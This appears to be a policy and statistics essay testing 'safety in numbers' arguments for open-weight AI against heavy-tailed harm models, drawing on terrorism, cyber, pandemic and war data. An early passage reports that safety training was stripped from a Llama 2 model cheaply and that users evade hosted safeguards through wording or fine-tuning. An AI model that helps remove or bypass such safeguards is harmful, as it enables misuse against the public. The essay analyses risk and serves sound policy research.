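# When aggregation arguments fail: heavy-tailed harms and widely distributed AI

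## The argument that many independent actors average out

The aggregation argument is that the effects of many independent actors average out, so wide distribution of artificial intelligence (AI) makes the total outcome safe. It is part of a dispute over who should hold the most capable AI systems. A developer that has trained a powerful model can keep it on its own computers and sell access, or publish it so that anyone can have a copy. Those who favour publication give mostly economic reasons, but they also argue that it protects against catastrophe, because if millions of people and thousands of organisations have comparable AI, no single error, theft or act of malice should be able to determine what happens to everyone.

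Insurers have successfully relied on this kind of reasoning for centuries. Whether it also works for pandemics, attacks on power grids or loss of human control over AI depends on conditions that insurers check before writing a policy. Participants in the AI debate mostly leave those conditions unstated.

### Open-weight and hosted models

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are adjusted in training until the model predicts text well. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, and which nobody can recall. A closed, or hosted, model stays on the developer's servers, and customers use it through a website, an app or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data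 and code, so Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the DeepSeek and Kimi models count as open-weight instead. According to Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, and the best of them trail closed models by months.

For safety, hosted and downloadable models differ mainly in how much control the developer keeps after release. A company that hosts a model can screen requests for signs of hacking or weapons work and close the accounts of people who make such requests. A downloaded model has no such filter, and its developer cannot revoke access, according to a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting in *Media Monitor* (2026). Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training only changes the weights, and anyone who has the weights can change them again. *Public Safety*,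 part of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), cites work in which Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 without hurting its performance.

Users also get around the safeguards of hosted models, by wording requests cleverly or by fine-tuning (training a model further on their own examples) where the host allows it. The host can respond by changing the filter or the model for everyone at once, but existing copies of an open model keep working. NTIA weighed this against the real benefits of open models, which let a firm process sensitive data without sending it to anyone and let outside researchers test a developer's safety claims for themselves.

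### Four versions of the argument

Several claims pass under the heading of safety in numbers, and each rests on a different mechanism.

The simplest version of the argument is that errors cancel. Some developers will make their models too compliant and others too cautious, and some users will overestimate a danger while others underestimate it. If these mistakes are unrelated, they roughly offset each other. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, applied a similar idea to values in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that any single superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) would have to rank some people's values above others', and so could not be benevolent to everyone. He would prefer that as many people and businesses as possible direct their own agents, which would check and compete with each other as firms do in an economy.

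Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, had described much the same picture in *My techno-optimism* (2023) as "polytheistic AI", in which many companies develop many AIs so that none grows far stronger than the rest. He was reporting other people's preference and had doubts about it. Ethereum's developers try to keep any one program from running more than half of the network. The share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from above 70% to under 45%, but only because people worked together to reduce it. Buterin expected a balance among self-improving AIs to be even less stable, since the strongest might quickly gain a lead that nothing could then reverse.

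Spreading risk differs from cancelling errors. If every hospital in a country uses one company's model, and that model has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year, there is a 1% chance that every hospital fails together. If twenty unrelated suppliers each serve an equal share of the hospitals, and each has the same 1% chance of failing, the expected share of hospitals that fail is still 1%, but the chance that they all fail in the same year is practically zero. However, at least one supplier now fails in about 18% of years. This is the reasoning behind "no single point of failure", and the tradeoff is worthwhile when a partial failure is tolerable.

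Another version of the argument holds that most users mean no harm and that defenders have more resources than attackers. Time reported that Zuckerberg used it in 2024, arguing that governments and large institutions would be able to check malicious users with less computing power, so long as everyone had models of a similar generation. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a US policy specialist, replied that not all large actors are benevolent. In his 2026 essay, Zuckerberg imagined a superhuman cybersecurity AI. If only one person had it, that person could break into almost any system, but if everyone had it, defenders would harden every system and everyone would be safer than today. This compares two extremes and leaves out the period in which attackers have the tool and many defenders have yet to use it.

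The last version of the argument is that a group judges better than one person. Its mathematical model is the Condorcet jury theorem. If each of n people independently answers a yes-or-no question correctly with the same probability p, and p is above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as n grows (and approaches 0 if p is below one half). When p is 0.6, a majority of 101 people is right about 98% of the time. Advocates of open weights make a similar argument when they say that a broad community will examine a published model better than its developer's own staff can. The theorem only loosely fits a search for flaws, because one reviewer who finds the flaw may be enough, however many others miss it.

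A related argument does not rely on averaging. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, cited in *Media Monitor*, holds that the clearest case for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Because this argument compares two dangers, someone could accept it and still believe that wide distribution is dangerous. Zuckerberg combines the two arguments, and critics objected. Platformer complained that he had turned AI safety into a question of who holds power, when the pressing question was whether anyone could control the systems. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, made a similar objection in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026).

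### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). A week earlier the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models. Policymakers in Washington responded by raising the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*). In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison read the letter as an attempt to head off American limits on open weights. The letter had 25 names when Nvidia first released it. Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, joined over the following weekend, and by 3 August the count had passed 270.

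Most of the letter is about economics, including cheaper access for small firms, competition, and customers' control over their own data and tools. Two paragraphs concern safety. In them, the signatories first concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control at release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They then argue that prohibition is the wrong response. Attackers already use advanced AI, they say, so defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks, and open models let many teams find and repair vulnerabilities. They also argue that keeping a model closed does not make it safe, because intruders can breach it, customers can misuse it, and outsiders may be unable to tell when it fails. They add that restricting the most advanced capabilities to a few closed models creates a few single points of failure.

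The letter includes the arguments from spread risk, well-equipped defenders and pooled scrutiny, but not the argument that errors cancel. The signatories do not estimate how much harm any of these mechanisms prevents, or how much the risks they concede add. Their main evidence is an analogy with open-source software, which in their view has shown that transparency can be more secure than obscurity. But the security of open-source software depends on maintainers who repair a program and users who install the repaired version. Someone who wants the flawed copy of a model can keep it, and the signatories come close to granting this in their concession about reversal. Their conclusion is modest, though. They write that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and the policy they oppose is a ban, so a reader can agree with them and still think some releases are reckless.

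Anthropic was the only frontier AI laboratory that declined to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days after the letter in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026). He denied that the company had ever sought a ban, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agreed with the signatories about access, customers' control and, for some uses, competition. He did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, for example, he feared that a capable model might let an attacker move quickly while defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to undergo mandatory safety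 tests before release, and the results to determine whether open models pose more risk.

Both sides have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* pointed out that Nvidia gains from every additional model that creates demand for its chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI earn their revenue from access to closed models. OpenAI signed the letter anyway, so business interest does not predict every position. The dispute is narrower than its publicity suggested. Neither side wants a ban, and both accept that nobody can withdraw weights after release. Amodei's "necessarily" is also stronger than some of the letter's wording. They disagree about whether attack or defence gains more when everyone has the same tool, and the letter contains no measurement that would settle this.

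### Ten thousand drivers

Averaging works well in cases like motor insurance. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 drivers. Each has a 5% chance each year of an accident that costs $4,000, and one driver's accident doesn't make anyone else's more likely. The expected loss per driver is 0.05 × $4,000, or $200. That figure is a poor guide to any one driver's actual loss, which will be either nothing or $4,000. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is $4,000 × √(0.05 × 0.95), or about $872, more than four times the expected loss.

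Now pool the drivers, writing σ for the $872 and n for their number. When losses are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up. The total of n losses therefore has a variance of nσ² and a standard deviation of σ√n. Dividing by n gives the spread of the average loss per driver:

σ√n / n = σ/√n = $872 / 100 ≈ $8.72

In about 95 years out of 100, the average will fall within two standard deviations of $200, roughly between $183 and $217. An insurer that charges each driver $230 will almost always collect enough to pay its claims. The standard deviation of the average falls as one over the square root of the number of drivers, so halving it takes four times as many drivers. By the law of large numbers, the average of independent losses drawn from the same distribution approaches the expected loss as the number of losses grows, provided that the expected loss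 is finite.

Pooling makes the average loss predictable, but not smaller. Ten thousand drivers together lose about $2 million a year, and 20,000 would lose about $4 million. In dollars, the total also becomes less certain as the pool grows, with a standard deviation of about $87,000 for 10,000 drivers and $123,000 for 20,000. The insurer can absorb this because its premium income doubles too. A society that gives a dangerous capability to twice as many people collects no premiums, so it needs the benefits or the protections to grow with the number of users. The law of large numbers does not guarantee that they will.

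### The four premises

Applying the drivers' arithmetic to AI requires four premises. They are a reconstruction, since advocates seldom state them all, and some would deny that they need all four.

- Independence: actors do not fail together. This is false if many of them share a model, a component or a flaw.
- Smallness: no single actor's harm dominates the total. This is false if losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are common enough for a few events to make up much of the total.
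- Additivity: harms and protections add up, so that good done in one place offsets damage in another. This is false if the outcome depends on the single worst act or the single weakest defence.
- Correctability: people can repair losses and learn from them. This is false if a loss is permanent, or arrives too fast for anyone to respond.

The drivers meet all of these conditions. Their accidents are unrelated, and one $4,000 claim is 0.2 per cent of the pool's yearly losses. The insurer's bill is the sum of the claims. Garages repair the cars, and the insurer sets next year's premiums from this year's record. Insurers help maintain these conditions by capping payouts and commonly excluding war, which would harm many customers at once.

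The versions of the argument depend on each premise to different degrees. Cancelling errors requires independence, smallness and additivity. Spreading risk depends mainly on independence, because twenty suppliers who build on the same flawed model are in effect one supplier. The claim that well-meaning users prevail depends on additivity, since their numbers matter only if many separate efforts add up to something that stops an attack. Pooled judgement requires reviewers who do not copy each other's mistakes. It also requires correctability, because finding a flaw helps only if someone can fix it in the copies already in use.

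Advocates' own caveats concern these same points, which is some evidence that the reconstruction is fair to them. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg writes that biological risk has few precedents and that society should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge. This comes close to stating correctability, because it assumes that the first examples will be small enough to learn from. He also grants that a self-improving AI system running on a fraction of the world's computing power could conceivably outweigh everyone else combined, in which case smallness would no longer hold. His remedy is for companies that share his aims to build enough computing power to stay competitive while committing most of it to people's own goals. Buterin returned to the subject in *d/acc* (2025) and made his support for decentralisation depend on technology that favours defence. Where attack has the advantage,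 he wrote, distributing power leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone who poses as a protector and then stays in power permanently.

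## Why averaging fails when losses are heavy-tailed

The smallness premise is that harms from AI resemble the 10,000 drivers' claims, none of which mattered much to the insurer. Suppose instead that the accidents are just as independent, but most cost a little and a very few cost more than all the others combined. Whether pooling still helps depends on how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger.

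### The Pareto law

The usual model for such losses is the Pareto law. The probability that a loss X exceeds an amount x is

P(X > x) = (θ/x)^α, for x ≥ θ

where θ is the smallest possible loss and α is the tail index. Doubling x divides the probability by 2^α, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. If the smallest loss is $1 million, the chance that a loss exceeds $100 million is one in a million when α is 3, one in 10,000 when α is 2, and one in 25 when α is 0.7.

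*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) cites a theorem that gives a mathematical reason for using this formula. If the distribution of the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold settles into a fixed shape as the threshold rises, that shape must be a generalized Pareto distribution. This family also includes distributions with thin tails or a hard upper limit, so the theorem does not imply that every risk is heavy-tailed.

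The tail index α determines whether losses have a finite mean and a finite standard deviation. When α is above 2, both are finite, and the drivers' formula σ/√n applies. When α is above 1 but no higher than 2, the mean is finite, at θα/(α − 1), but the standard deviation is infinite, so the formula no longer applies. When α is 1 or less, both are infinite.

The mean loss can be infinite even though every individual loss is finite. Suppose losses are sorted into bands of $1 million to $10 million, $10 million to $100 million, and so on without end. When α is 1, losses in each band are ten times larger than in the band below and ten times rarer, so every band adds the same amount to the mean, about $2.3 million, and the mean is infinite. When α is 0.7, each band adds about twice as much as the one below it, so the mean is again infinite. When α is 1.4, each band adds only 40% as much as the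 one below it, and the contributions sum to a mean of $3.5 million.

### The largest loss

The largest of n losses will be roughly the size that one loss in n exceeds. Setting n(θ/x)^α equal to 1 and solving for x gives

x = θ · n^(1/α)

Multiplying the number of actors by ten therefore makes the largest loss about 3 times as large when α is 2, and about 27 times as large when α is 0.7. The drivers' largest claim is $4,000 no matter how many drivers there are.

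With a finite mean, the total grows in proportion to n and the largest loss grows more slowly, so its share of the total shrinks. Among 10,000 losses with α at 2, the largest is around 100θ and the total around 20,000θ, so the largest is about 0.5% of the total, close to the drivers' case. When α is below 1, the total and the largest loss both grow as n^(1/α), so the share does not shrink. For large n, the ratio of the total to the largest loss averages 1/(1 − α), which is about 3.3 when α is 0.7. The largest loss then makes up at least 30% of the total on average, whether there are ten thousand losses or ten million. The smallness premise therefore fails when α is below 1, even if more actors are added.

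The law of large numbers also fails when the mean is infinite. Chen and Wang point out that the average of n independent losses then grows without limit as n increases. Its typical size grows as n^(1/α − 1), so with α at 0.7, a pool ten times larger typically has an average loss about 2.7 times higher. An insurer that set its premium from last year's average and then grew to ten times as many customers would typically charge far too little, even though no customer had become riskier.

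### Spreading an infinite-mean loss

An average that never settles could still be better than a single loss. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved that it is worse. They considered someone who divides a fixed exposure among n independent Pareto losses with the same tail index, at or below 1. The shares w₁, …, wₙ add up to 1. For every threshold x above θ, and provided that at least two shares are positive,

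P(w₁X₁ + … + wₙXₙ > x) > P(X₁ > x)

The spread portfolio is more likely than the single loss to exceed $2 million, and also to exceed $2 billion. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. Anyone who prefers smaller losses, and whose preferences can rank the two options, should keep the single loss, however cautious or bold they are.

The case of two equal shares with α = 1 and θ = 1 has an exact solution. The average of the two losses exceeds x when their sum exceeds 2x. If the first loss is above 2x − 1, the sum is certain to pass, because the second loss is at least 1. If the first loss is some smaller amount y, the second must exceed 2x − y. Adding the two possibilities gives

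1/(2x − 1) + ∫ (1/y²) · 1/(2x − y) dy = 1/x + ln(2x − 1)/(2x²)

where the integral runs from 1 to 2x − 1. A single loss exceeds x with probability 1/x, so the logarithmic term is the penalty for spreading. At x = 10 the average exceeds the threshold with probability 11.5%, against 10% for one loss. Most of this comes from a single large loss. Any loss above 19 is enough by itself, and the chance that at least one of the two is above 19 is already 10.2%. Pairs of middling losses, such as 12 and 9, supply the rest.

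A penalty of 1.5 percentage points is modest, and at x = 100 it almost disappears (1.03% against 1%). With heavier tails, it persists and grows with the number of pieces. When x is high, the average of n losses exceeds it almost only when one loss exceeds about nx. Each loss is about n^α times less likely to exceed nx than x, but any of the n losses could do so, so spreading multiplies the chance of the average exceeding x by about n^(1 − α). With 100 equal pieces, the chance falls to about a hundredth of its original value if α is 2, but becomes about four times as large if α is 0.7. Earlier researchers established this result for very high thresholds, and Chen and colleagues extended it to all thresholds.

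They also proved that nothing similar can happen when the mean is finite, except in the trivial case where all the losses are always equal. The mean of a loss is the area under the curve of P(X > x). Spreading leaves a finite mean unchanged, so the curves with and without spreading enclose the same area, and one cannot lie above the other everywhere. If spreading makes the loss more likely to exceed some thresholds, it must make it less likely to exceed others.

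Most holders of a powerful AI model will never cause a catastrophe, so assuming that everyone suffers a Pareto loss may seem too pessimistic. The second part of the theorem addresses this by having each loss occur only if some rare triggering event happens. The triggers may be shared or separate. Chen and colleagues compared the spread portfolio with a single loss whose trigger is as likely as the weighted average of the others, and spreading was still worse at every threshold. A person who spreads the risk is hit more often and loses less each time, but when α is 1 or less, the extra frequency outweighs the smaller size.

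*Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed that the harm accumulates, because each further equal piece makes the average larger in the same sense. The paper is mainly about gains, for which the conclusion reverses. If profits follow an infinite-mean Pareto law, as some researchers have found for technological innovations, an investor who spreads money over more projects has a better chance of exceeding any given level of profit. This is a point in favour of wide access to AI, since it supports spreading the search for discoveries, though the same mathematics counts against spreading catastrophic risks.

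### One basket chosen at random

These comparisons mostly assume that the losses are alike, but holders of AI differ in competence and in how much damage they could do. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (Vincent, 2026) compares a spread portfolio with a lottery that puts everything in one basket. For example, a government could give 60% of a dangerous task to one laboratory and 40% to another, or it could draw lots and give the whole task to the first with probability 60% or to the second with probability 40%.

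When expected losses are finite, the ordinary advice to diversify holds because the spread portfolio has the same expected loss as the lottery and varies less. But when losses are independent and Pareto-distributed with tail indices of 1 or less, the spread portfolio is at least as likely as the lottery to exceed any threshold, even if the laboratories differ in their tail indices and smallest losses.

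Vincent's proof depends on how scaling down a Pareto loss changes the chance that it exceeds a high threshold. Reducing the loss to a fraction w of its size multiplies that chance by w^α. If α is 0.7, halving the loss leaves 62% of the original chance, so two halves together have about 1.23 times the original chance. If α is 2, halving the loss leaves 25%, so two halves together have only half the original chance.

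An infinite mean does not guarantee the result at every threshold. Chen, Hu and colleagues give a counterexample based on the St. Petersburg lottery, which pays 2^k dollars with probability 2^(−k) and has an infinite mean. One ticket pays $8 or more with probability 25%, but the average of three tickets reaches $8 with probability only 23.8%. The result fails here because the possible payouts are separated by jumps. Real harms will not follow a smooth Pareto curve exactly, so the claim about every threshold is best treated as a claim about a model. The claim about very high thresholds, where catastrophes are found, needs only a tail that behaves like a power law with α below 1.

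### Tail indices between 1 and 2

Ibragimov (2009), in *Portfolio diversification and value at risk under thick-tailedness*, found that the usual case for diversification survives moderately heavy tails and reverses only for extremely heavy ones. When α lies between 1 and 2, the average does approach the true mean, but slowly. The error in the total is about as large as the largest loss, which grows as n^(1/α). Dividing by n gives the typical error in the average:

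n^(1/α) / n = n^(1/α − 1)

For the drivers, a hundredfold increase in numbers cuts the error to a tenth. When α is 1.4, the same increase cuts it only to about 27%, and cutting it to a tenth requires roughly 3,200 times as many actors.

The aggregation argument is weaker in this range, but not refuted. An advocate can still say that enough independent actors will produce a predictable average. Anyone who plans on that basis has to know how many actors are enough, and a rule of thumb from ordinary insurance will give a number that is much too small.

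### Dividing a risk and adding to it

In all the theorems about spread portfolios, total exposure stays the same, so someone who splits it into 100 pieces holds a hundredth of each loss. Some proposals for distributing AI fit this pattern. For example, each of the twenty hospital suppliers can do only about a twentieth of the damage. The July 2026 open letter's warning about single points of failure is an argument of this type.

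Publishing a model's weights is different, because a copy does not become weaker when other people have copies. Each new holder adds another possible loss at full size, and society bears the sum. Ten times as many holders produce ten times the expected harm if the mean is finite, and a typical total about 27 times as large if the tail index α is 0.7. The table compares the two situations.

| Tail index α | Largest loss with ten times as many actors | Total loss with ten times as many actors | Chance of passing a high threshold when one exposure is split 100 ways |
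|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 times as large | 10 times as large | 1/100 of the original |
| 1.4 | 5.2 times as large | 10 times as large | about 1/6 of the original |
| 0.7 | 27 times as large | 27 times as large | 4 times the original |

Independence does not reduce the risk in the bottom row. In *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024) proved that the sum of N independent infinite-mean losses is at least as likely to exceed any threshold as N times a single loss, where N is itself random, as it is for an insurer who does not know how many claims will arrive. By this measure, a thousand actors who fail separately would be worse than a thousand who all suffer the identical loss.

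This arithmetic holds the behaviour of each actor fixed, and advocates of open models would object to that. They expect wide access to strengthen defences, which could make harmful incidents rarer or smaller. The Pareto law shows how much improvement they would need. If each of n actors has a small probability p of causing an incident, the chance that some incident exceeds a catastrophic size x is about

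n · p · (θ/x)^α

If n grows tenfold, making each actor ten times less likely to cause an incident cancels the increase, whatever the tail index. Cancelling it by making incidents smaller requires θ to fall by a factor of 10^(1/α), which is about 3 when α is 2 and about 27 when α is 0.7. Prevention therefore helps much more than damage control when tails are heaviest. Anyone who claims that open models help defenders should specify whether the models improve prevention or damage control.

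### Losses with an upper limit

The world contains a finite amount of money and a finite number of people, so no actual harm has an infinite mean, and a sceptic could conclude that the theorems are irrelevant. Chen and Wang accept the premise but defend infinite-mean models because they often fit the data better. A finite average in the data does not rule out such a model, since any actual record has a finite average whatever produced it. Chen and colleagues add in their 2024 paper that nobody can be certain a real dataset comes from an infinite-mean distribution.

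Imposing a limit on losses also makes the mean depend on the limit chosen. With α = 0.7 and a smallest loss of $1 million, the mean is about $208 million if no loss can exceed $1 trillion, and about $417 million if the limit is $10 trillion. Either estimate of expected harm therefore mostly reflects the choice of limit, and there is little evidence to guide that choice for unprecedented catastrophes.

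In *The limits of diversification when losses may be large*, Ibragimov and Walden (2007) showed that spreading can still increase risk when losses are bounded, as long as they range over a large enough interval. How large depends on the number of risks and the heaviness of the tail. Ibragimov and Walden argue that an unbounded model is a reasonable approximation when there are few risks compared with the range of possible losses. Chen and colleagues give a precise version for Pareto losses in their 2024 paper. If each loss is capped at c and each of n actors holds an equal share, spreading remains worse at every threshold up to c/n.

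With the $1 trillion limit and α still at 0.7, someone who holds one such loss has a 0.16% chance of losing more than $10 billion. Splitting the exposure into 100 equal pieces raises that chance to about 0.6%, because one piece reaching its limit is enough to pass that threshold. Splitting it into 1,000 pieces makes the chance practically zero, because each piece can lose at most $1 billion and about ten would have to reach their limits together. The 100-way split still protects well against the worst outcomes. A single holder has about a one in 10,000 chance of losing more than $500 billion, while the holder of 100 pieces would need dozens of enormous losses at once to lose that much.

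A limit thus restores the finite mean, the finite standard deviation and, eventually, the law of large numbers. But averaging works much more slowly for these losses, because their standard deviation is about 47 times the mean, compared with 4.4 times for the drivers. Reducing the standard deviation of the average to 10% of the mean takes about 1,900 drivers but some 224,000 of these losses. By then the total is predictable, but if each loss belongs to a new actor and is not a slice of a fixed exposure, the expected total is about $47 trillion, more than any society could pay.

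The smallness premise is sound when the limit on each loss is low and users act independently. If the worst that any user of an AI tool can do is empty one victim's bank account, for example, the harm resembles motor claims. High limits are more dangerous for a society than for an insurer, because someone else bears the damage above an insurer's cap, while a society bears the whole loss. If the only limit is the size of the world's population, a society that reaches it cannot recover.

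The reversal between 100 pieces and 1,000 creates a practical difficulty for insurers of earthquakes and hurricanes. In *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2009) modelled a market whose insurers together have enough capacity to share catastrophic risks fully. Each may still refuse to offer cover, or to join a reinsurance market in which insurers insure one another. This can happen when losses are heavy-tailed and insurers have limited liability, so that none can lose more than its own capital. Pooling with a few others may be worse for an insurer than not pooling, even if pooling with everyone would be better, so no insurer wants to start before the others. Ibragimov and colleagues concluded that a central agency might have to coordinate the sharing.

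Chen and colleagues found a starker result for losses without a limit. In their model market, participants who each begin with one infinite-mean loss never share them in equilibrium, and at most they swap whole losses. They can gain by passing losses to outsiders who tolerate risk better. These models describe insurance, where one party can pay another to take on a loss, but deaths from a pandemic can't be transferred this way. The warning about small numbers applies more easily to such harms. If several AI developers divide a fixed exposure to heavy-tailed harm, going from one developer to five could raise the risk of catastrophe even if going to thousands would lower it.

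## How heavy-tailed the relevant harms are

Researchers have estimated the tail index α for several kinds of harm that AI could make worse, including terrorist attacks, cyber losses, pandemics and wars. Most estimates lie between 0.5 and 1.5, and the mean is infinite when α is 1 or less. There are too few recorded AI losses to estimate an index for AI itself, so any judgement about whether the smallness premise holds has to rely on these related harms.

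Published figures are easy to misread because researchers use different conventions. The tail index describes the chance that a loss exceeds x, but papers on terrorism and war usually report the exponent of the probability density, which describes how common losses of about size x are. The density is the slope of the exceedance curve, so it falls as x^(−α−1), where α is the tail index, and its exponent is larger by one. An exponent of 2.4 in a terrorism paper therefore means a tail index of about 1.4. These papers also write their exponent as α, so a reader could mistake 2.4 for the tail index and wrongly conclude that deaths from terrorism have a finite standard deviation. Insurance researchers often report ξ, the reciprocal of the tail index, so a larger number means a heavier tail.

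### Estimating a tail index

The usual tool is the Hill estimator. The analyst picks a threshold u, takes the k losses above it, and computes

α̂ = k / [ln(X₁/u) + ln(X₂/u) + … + ln(Xₖ/u)]

This works because the logarithm of X/u averages 1/α when losses above u follow a Pareto law. Suppose five losses exceed a threshold of $10 million, at $12 million, $15 million, $20 million, $40 million and $300 million. The logarithms add up to 6.07, so the estimate of α is 5/6.07, or 0.82. Without the $300 million loss, the estimate would be 1.5. A Pareto law has a finite mean only when α is above 1, so including that one loss changes the implied mean from finite to infinite.

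Larger samples reduce this problem slowly. With k losses, the standard error is about α/√k, a formula that *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) uses to put an interval around its estimate. With 25 losses, the standard error is 20% of the estimate, so an estimate of 0.8 is consistent with a true value of 1. With 1,000 losses, it is about 3%.

Choosing the threshold is also difficult. If it is too low, the sample includes ordinary losses that do not follow a power law, and if it is too high, hardly any data remain. Analysts usually plot the estimate for many values of k and look for a flat stretch. In Chen and Wang's plot for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, the estimate settles near 0.85, but they warn that some datasets have no flat stretch. Data on the cost of nuclear accidents come close to having none. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions*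 (2023) estimates α for these costs at 0.49 from the 64 largest events, 0.76 from the 31 largest and 0.57 from the 13 largest.

### Terrorist attacks

Terrorism is one of the better-documented harms. In *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) examined whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a statistical outlier. Their database covered 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007, of which 994 killed ten or more people. A power law with a density exponent of 2.4 fitted the attacks that killed at least ten people well, so α is about 1.4.

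A rough version of their calculation starts with the attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people by the database's count. Under the fitted curve, the chance that an attack with at least ten deaths reaches that size is (10/2,749)^1.4, or about one in 2,600. With 994 such attacks, the expected number that reach it is 0.38, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or 32%.

This treats α as known exactly. To allow for uncertainty, Clauset and Woodard removed the New York attack from the data and created 10,000 artificial datasets by randomly sampling the remaining attacks with replacement. They refitted the curve to each dataset and averaged the resulting probabilities. With the threshold fixed at ten deaths, the chance of at least one attack as large as New York's was 30%, with a 90% interval from 20% to 40%. When they estimated the threshold separately for each dataset, the chance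 rose to 35% and the interval widened to between 18% and 67%. They also tried two curves whose tails eventually thin out faster than any power law. The stretched exponential gave 19% and the log-normal gave 11%. Clauset and Woodard could not tell from the data which curve was right, so they gave a range of 11% to 35%. They concluded that the attack was not an outlier, even though it killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest in the database.

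Other choices of data give quite different tails. Attacks recorded before 1998 were mostly international (attacker and target came from different countries). They make up 12% of the database but have an index of only about 0.9, and alone imply a 48% chance of an attack on the scale of New York's. A second database, with a broader definition of terrorism, gave an index of about 1.9 for attacks with at least 39 deaths, but the repeated fits fell into two clusters, the larger of which was near 1.4.

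The index also depends on what counts as one event. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, explain that the main database treats each target, city and day separately, so 11 September appears as three attacks. A similar choice arises for AI misuse, where one operator may hit dozens of victims in a campaign.

*The Annals of Applied Statistics* published the 2013 paper with six comments and a rejoinder. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, noted that commenters questioned how best to model rare events and whether attacks are independent draws from one distribution. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) made the most concrete criticism, in *Discussion of "Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events"*. They generated artificial data with a known chance of catastrophe, ran Clauset and Woodard's code on it 1,000 times in each of six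 set-ups, and counted how often the 90% intervals contained the true chance. The intervals did so about 90% of the time in four set-ups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two. In the 71% case, the data came from a generalized Pareto distribution, and the method tended to choose too low a threshold and too heavy a tail.

Clauset and Woodard conceded part of this in the paper. They wrote that it would be foolish to believe strongly in independent, identical draws at fine scales or over very long periods, but argued that the worldwide pattern over forty years was consistent with the assumption. Their results also show that fixing the threshold makes the interval too narrow. The criticism doesn't overturn the central finding, because every curve they tried gives a chance well above 1%, but it does mean the true index could plausibly be somewhat above 1.4.

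### Cyber losses, pandemics, wars and nuclear accidents

For cyber losses, Chen and Wang's review gives tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7, citing studies by Eling and Wirfs and by Eling and Schnell. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also found infinite-mean losses between 2008 and 2020, largely regardless of business sector. *Building up Cyber Resilience* reached a milder estimate of about 1.0, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 1.8, which implies that only about 21 losses lay above the threshold. By all these estimates, cyber losses are far heavier-tailed than motor claims, but there is some doubt about whether their mean is infinite.

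*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. Cirillo and Taleb estimated ξ at 1.62 from the roughly 25 epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, so α is about 0.6. The standard error on ξ is 0.52, which gives a 95% interval for α of roughly 0.4 to 1.7.

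An epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive, so Cirillo and Taleb regard the infinite mean as only apparent. They stretched the scale of death tolls so that the world's population lay at infinity, fitted the curve to the stretched data, and converted the result back to the original scale. This gave an estimated mean of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record. The historical average is lower because 25 epidemics are too few to include the largest death tolls possible under the fitted curve.

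Ancient death tolls are unreliable, so Cirillo and Taleb varied each one by up to 20% in 10,000 copies of the data and found that the tail stayed just as heavy. This test addresses random errors, but not epidemics that chroniclers never recorded. If those were mostly near the lower end of the tail, the true index would be higher. The record also consists of natural outbreaks, so it is evidence about how large an epidemic can become once it spreads, but not about how often someone might start one deliberately.

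Interstate wars have the clearest evidence of an index below 1. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) fitted battle deaths in the 51 largest wars between 1823 and 2003 and found a density exponent of 1.53, or α of about 0.53, with a standard error of 0.07. The sizes of the wars and the timing of their outbreaks were both statistically indistinguishable from independent draws. Interstate wars therefore appear to satisfy the independence premise but violate the smallness premise. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) found fewer very large cases among civil wars since 1946.

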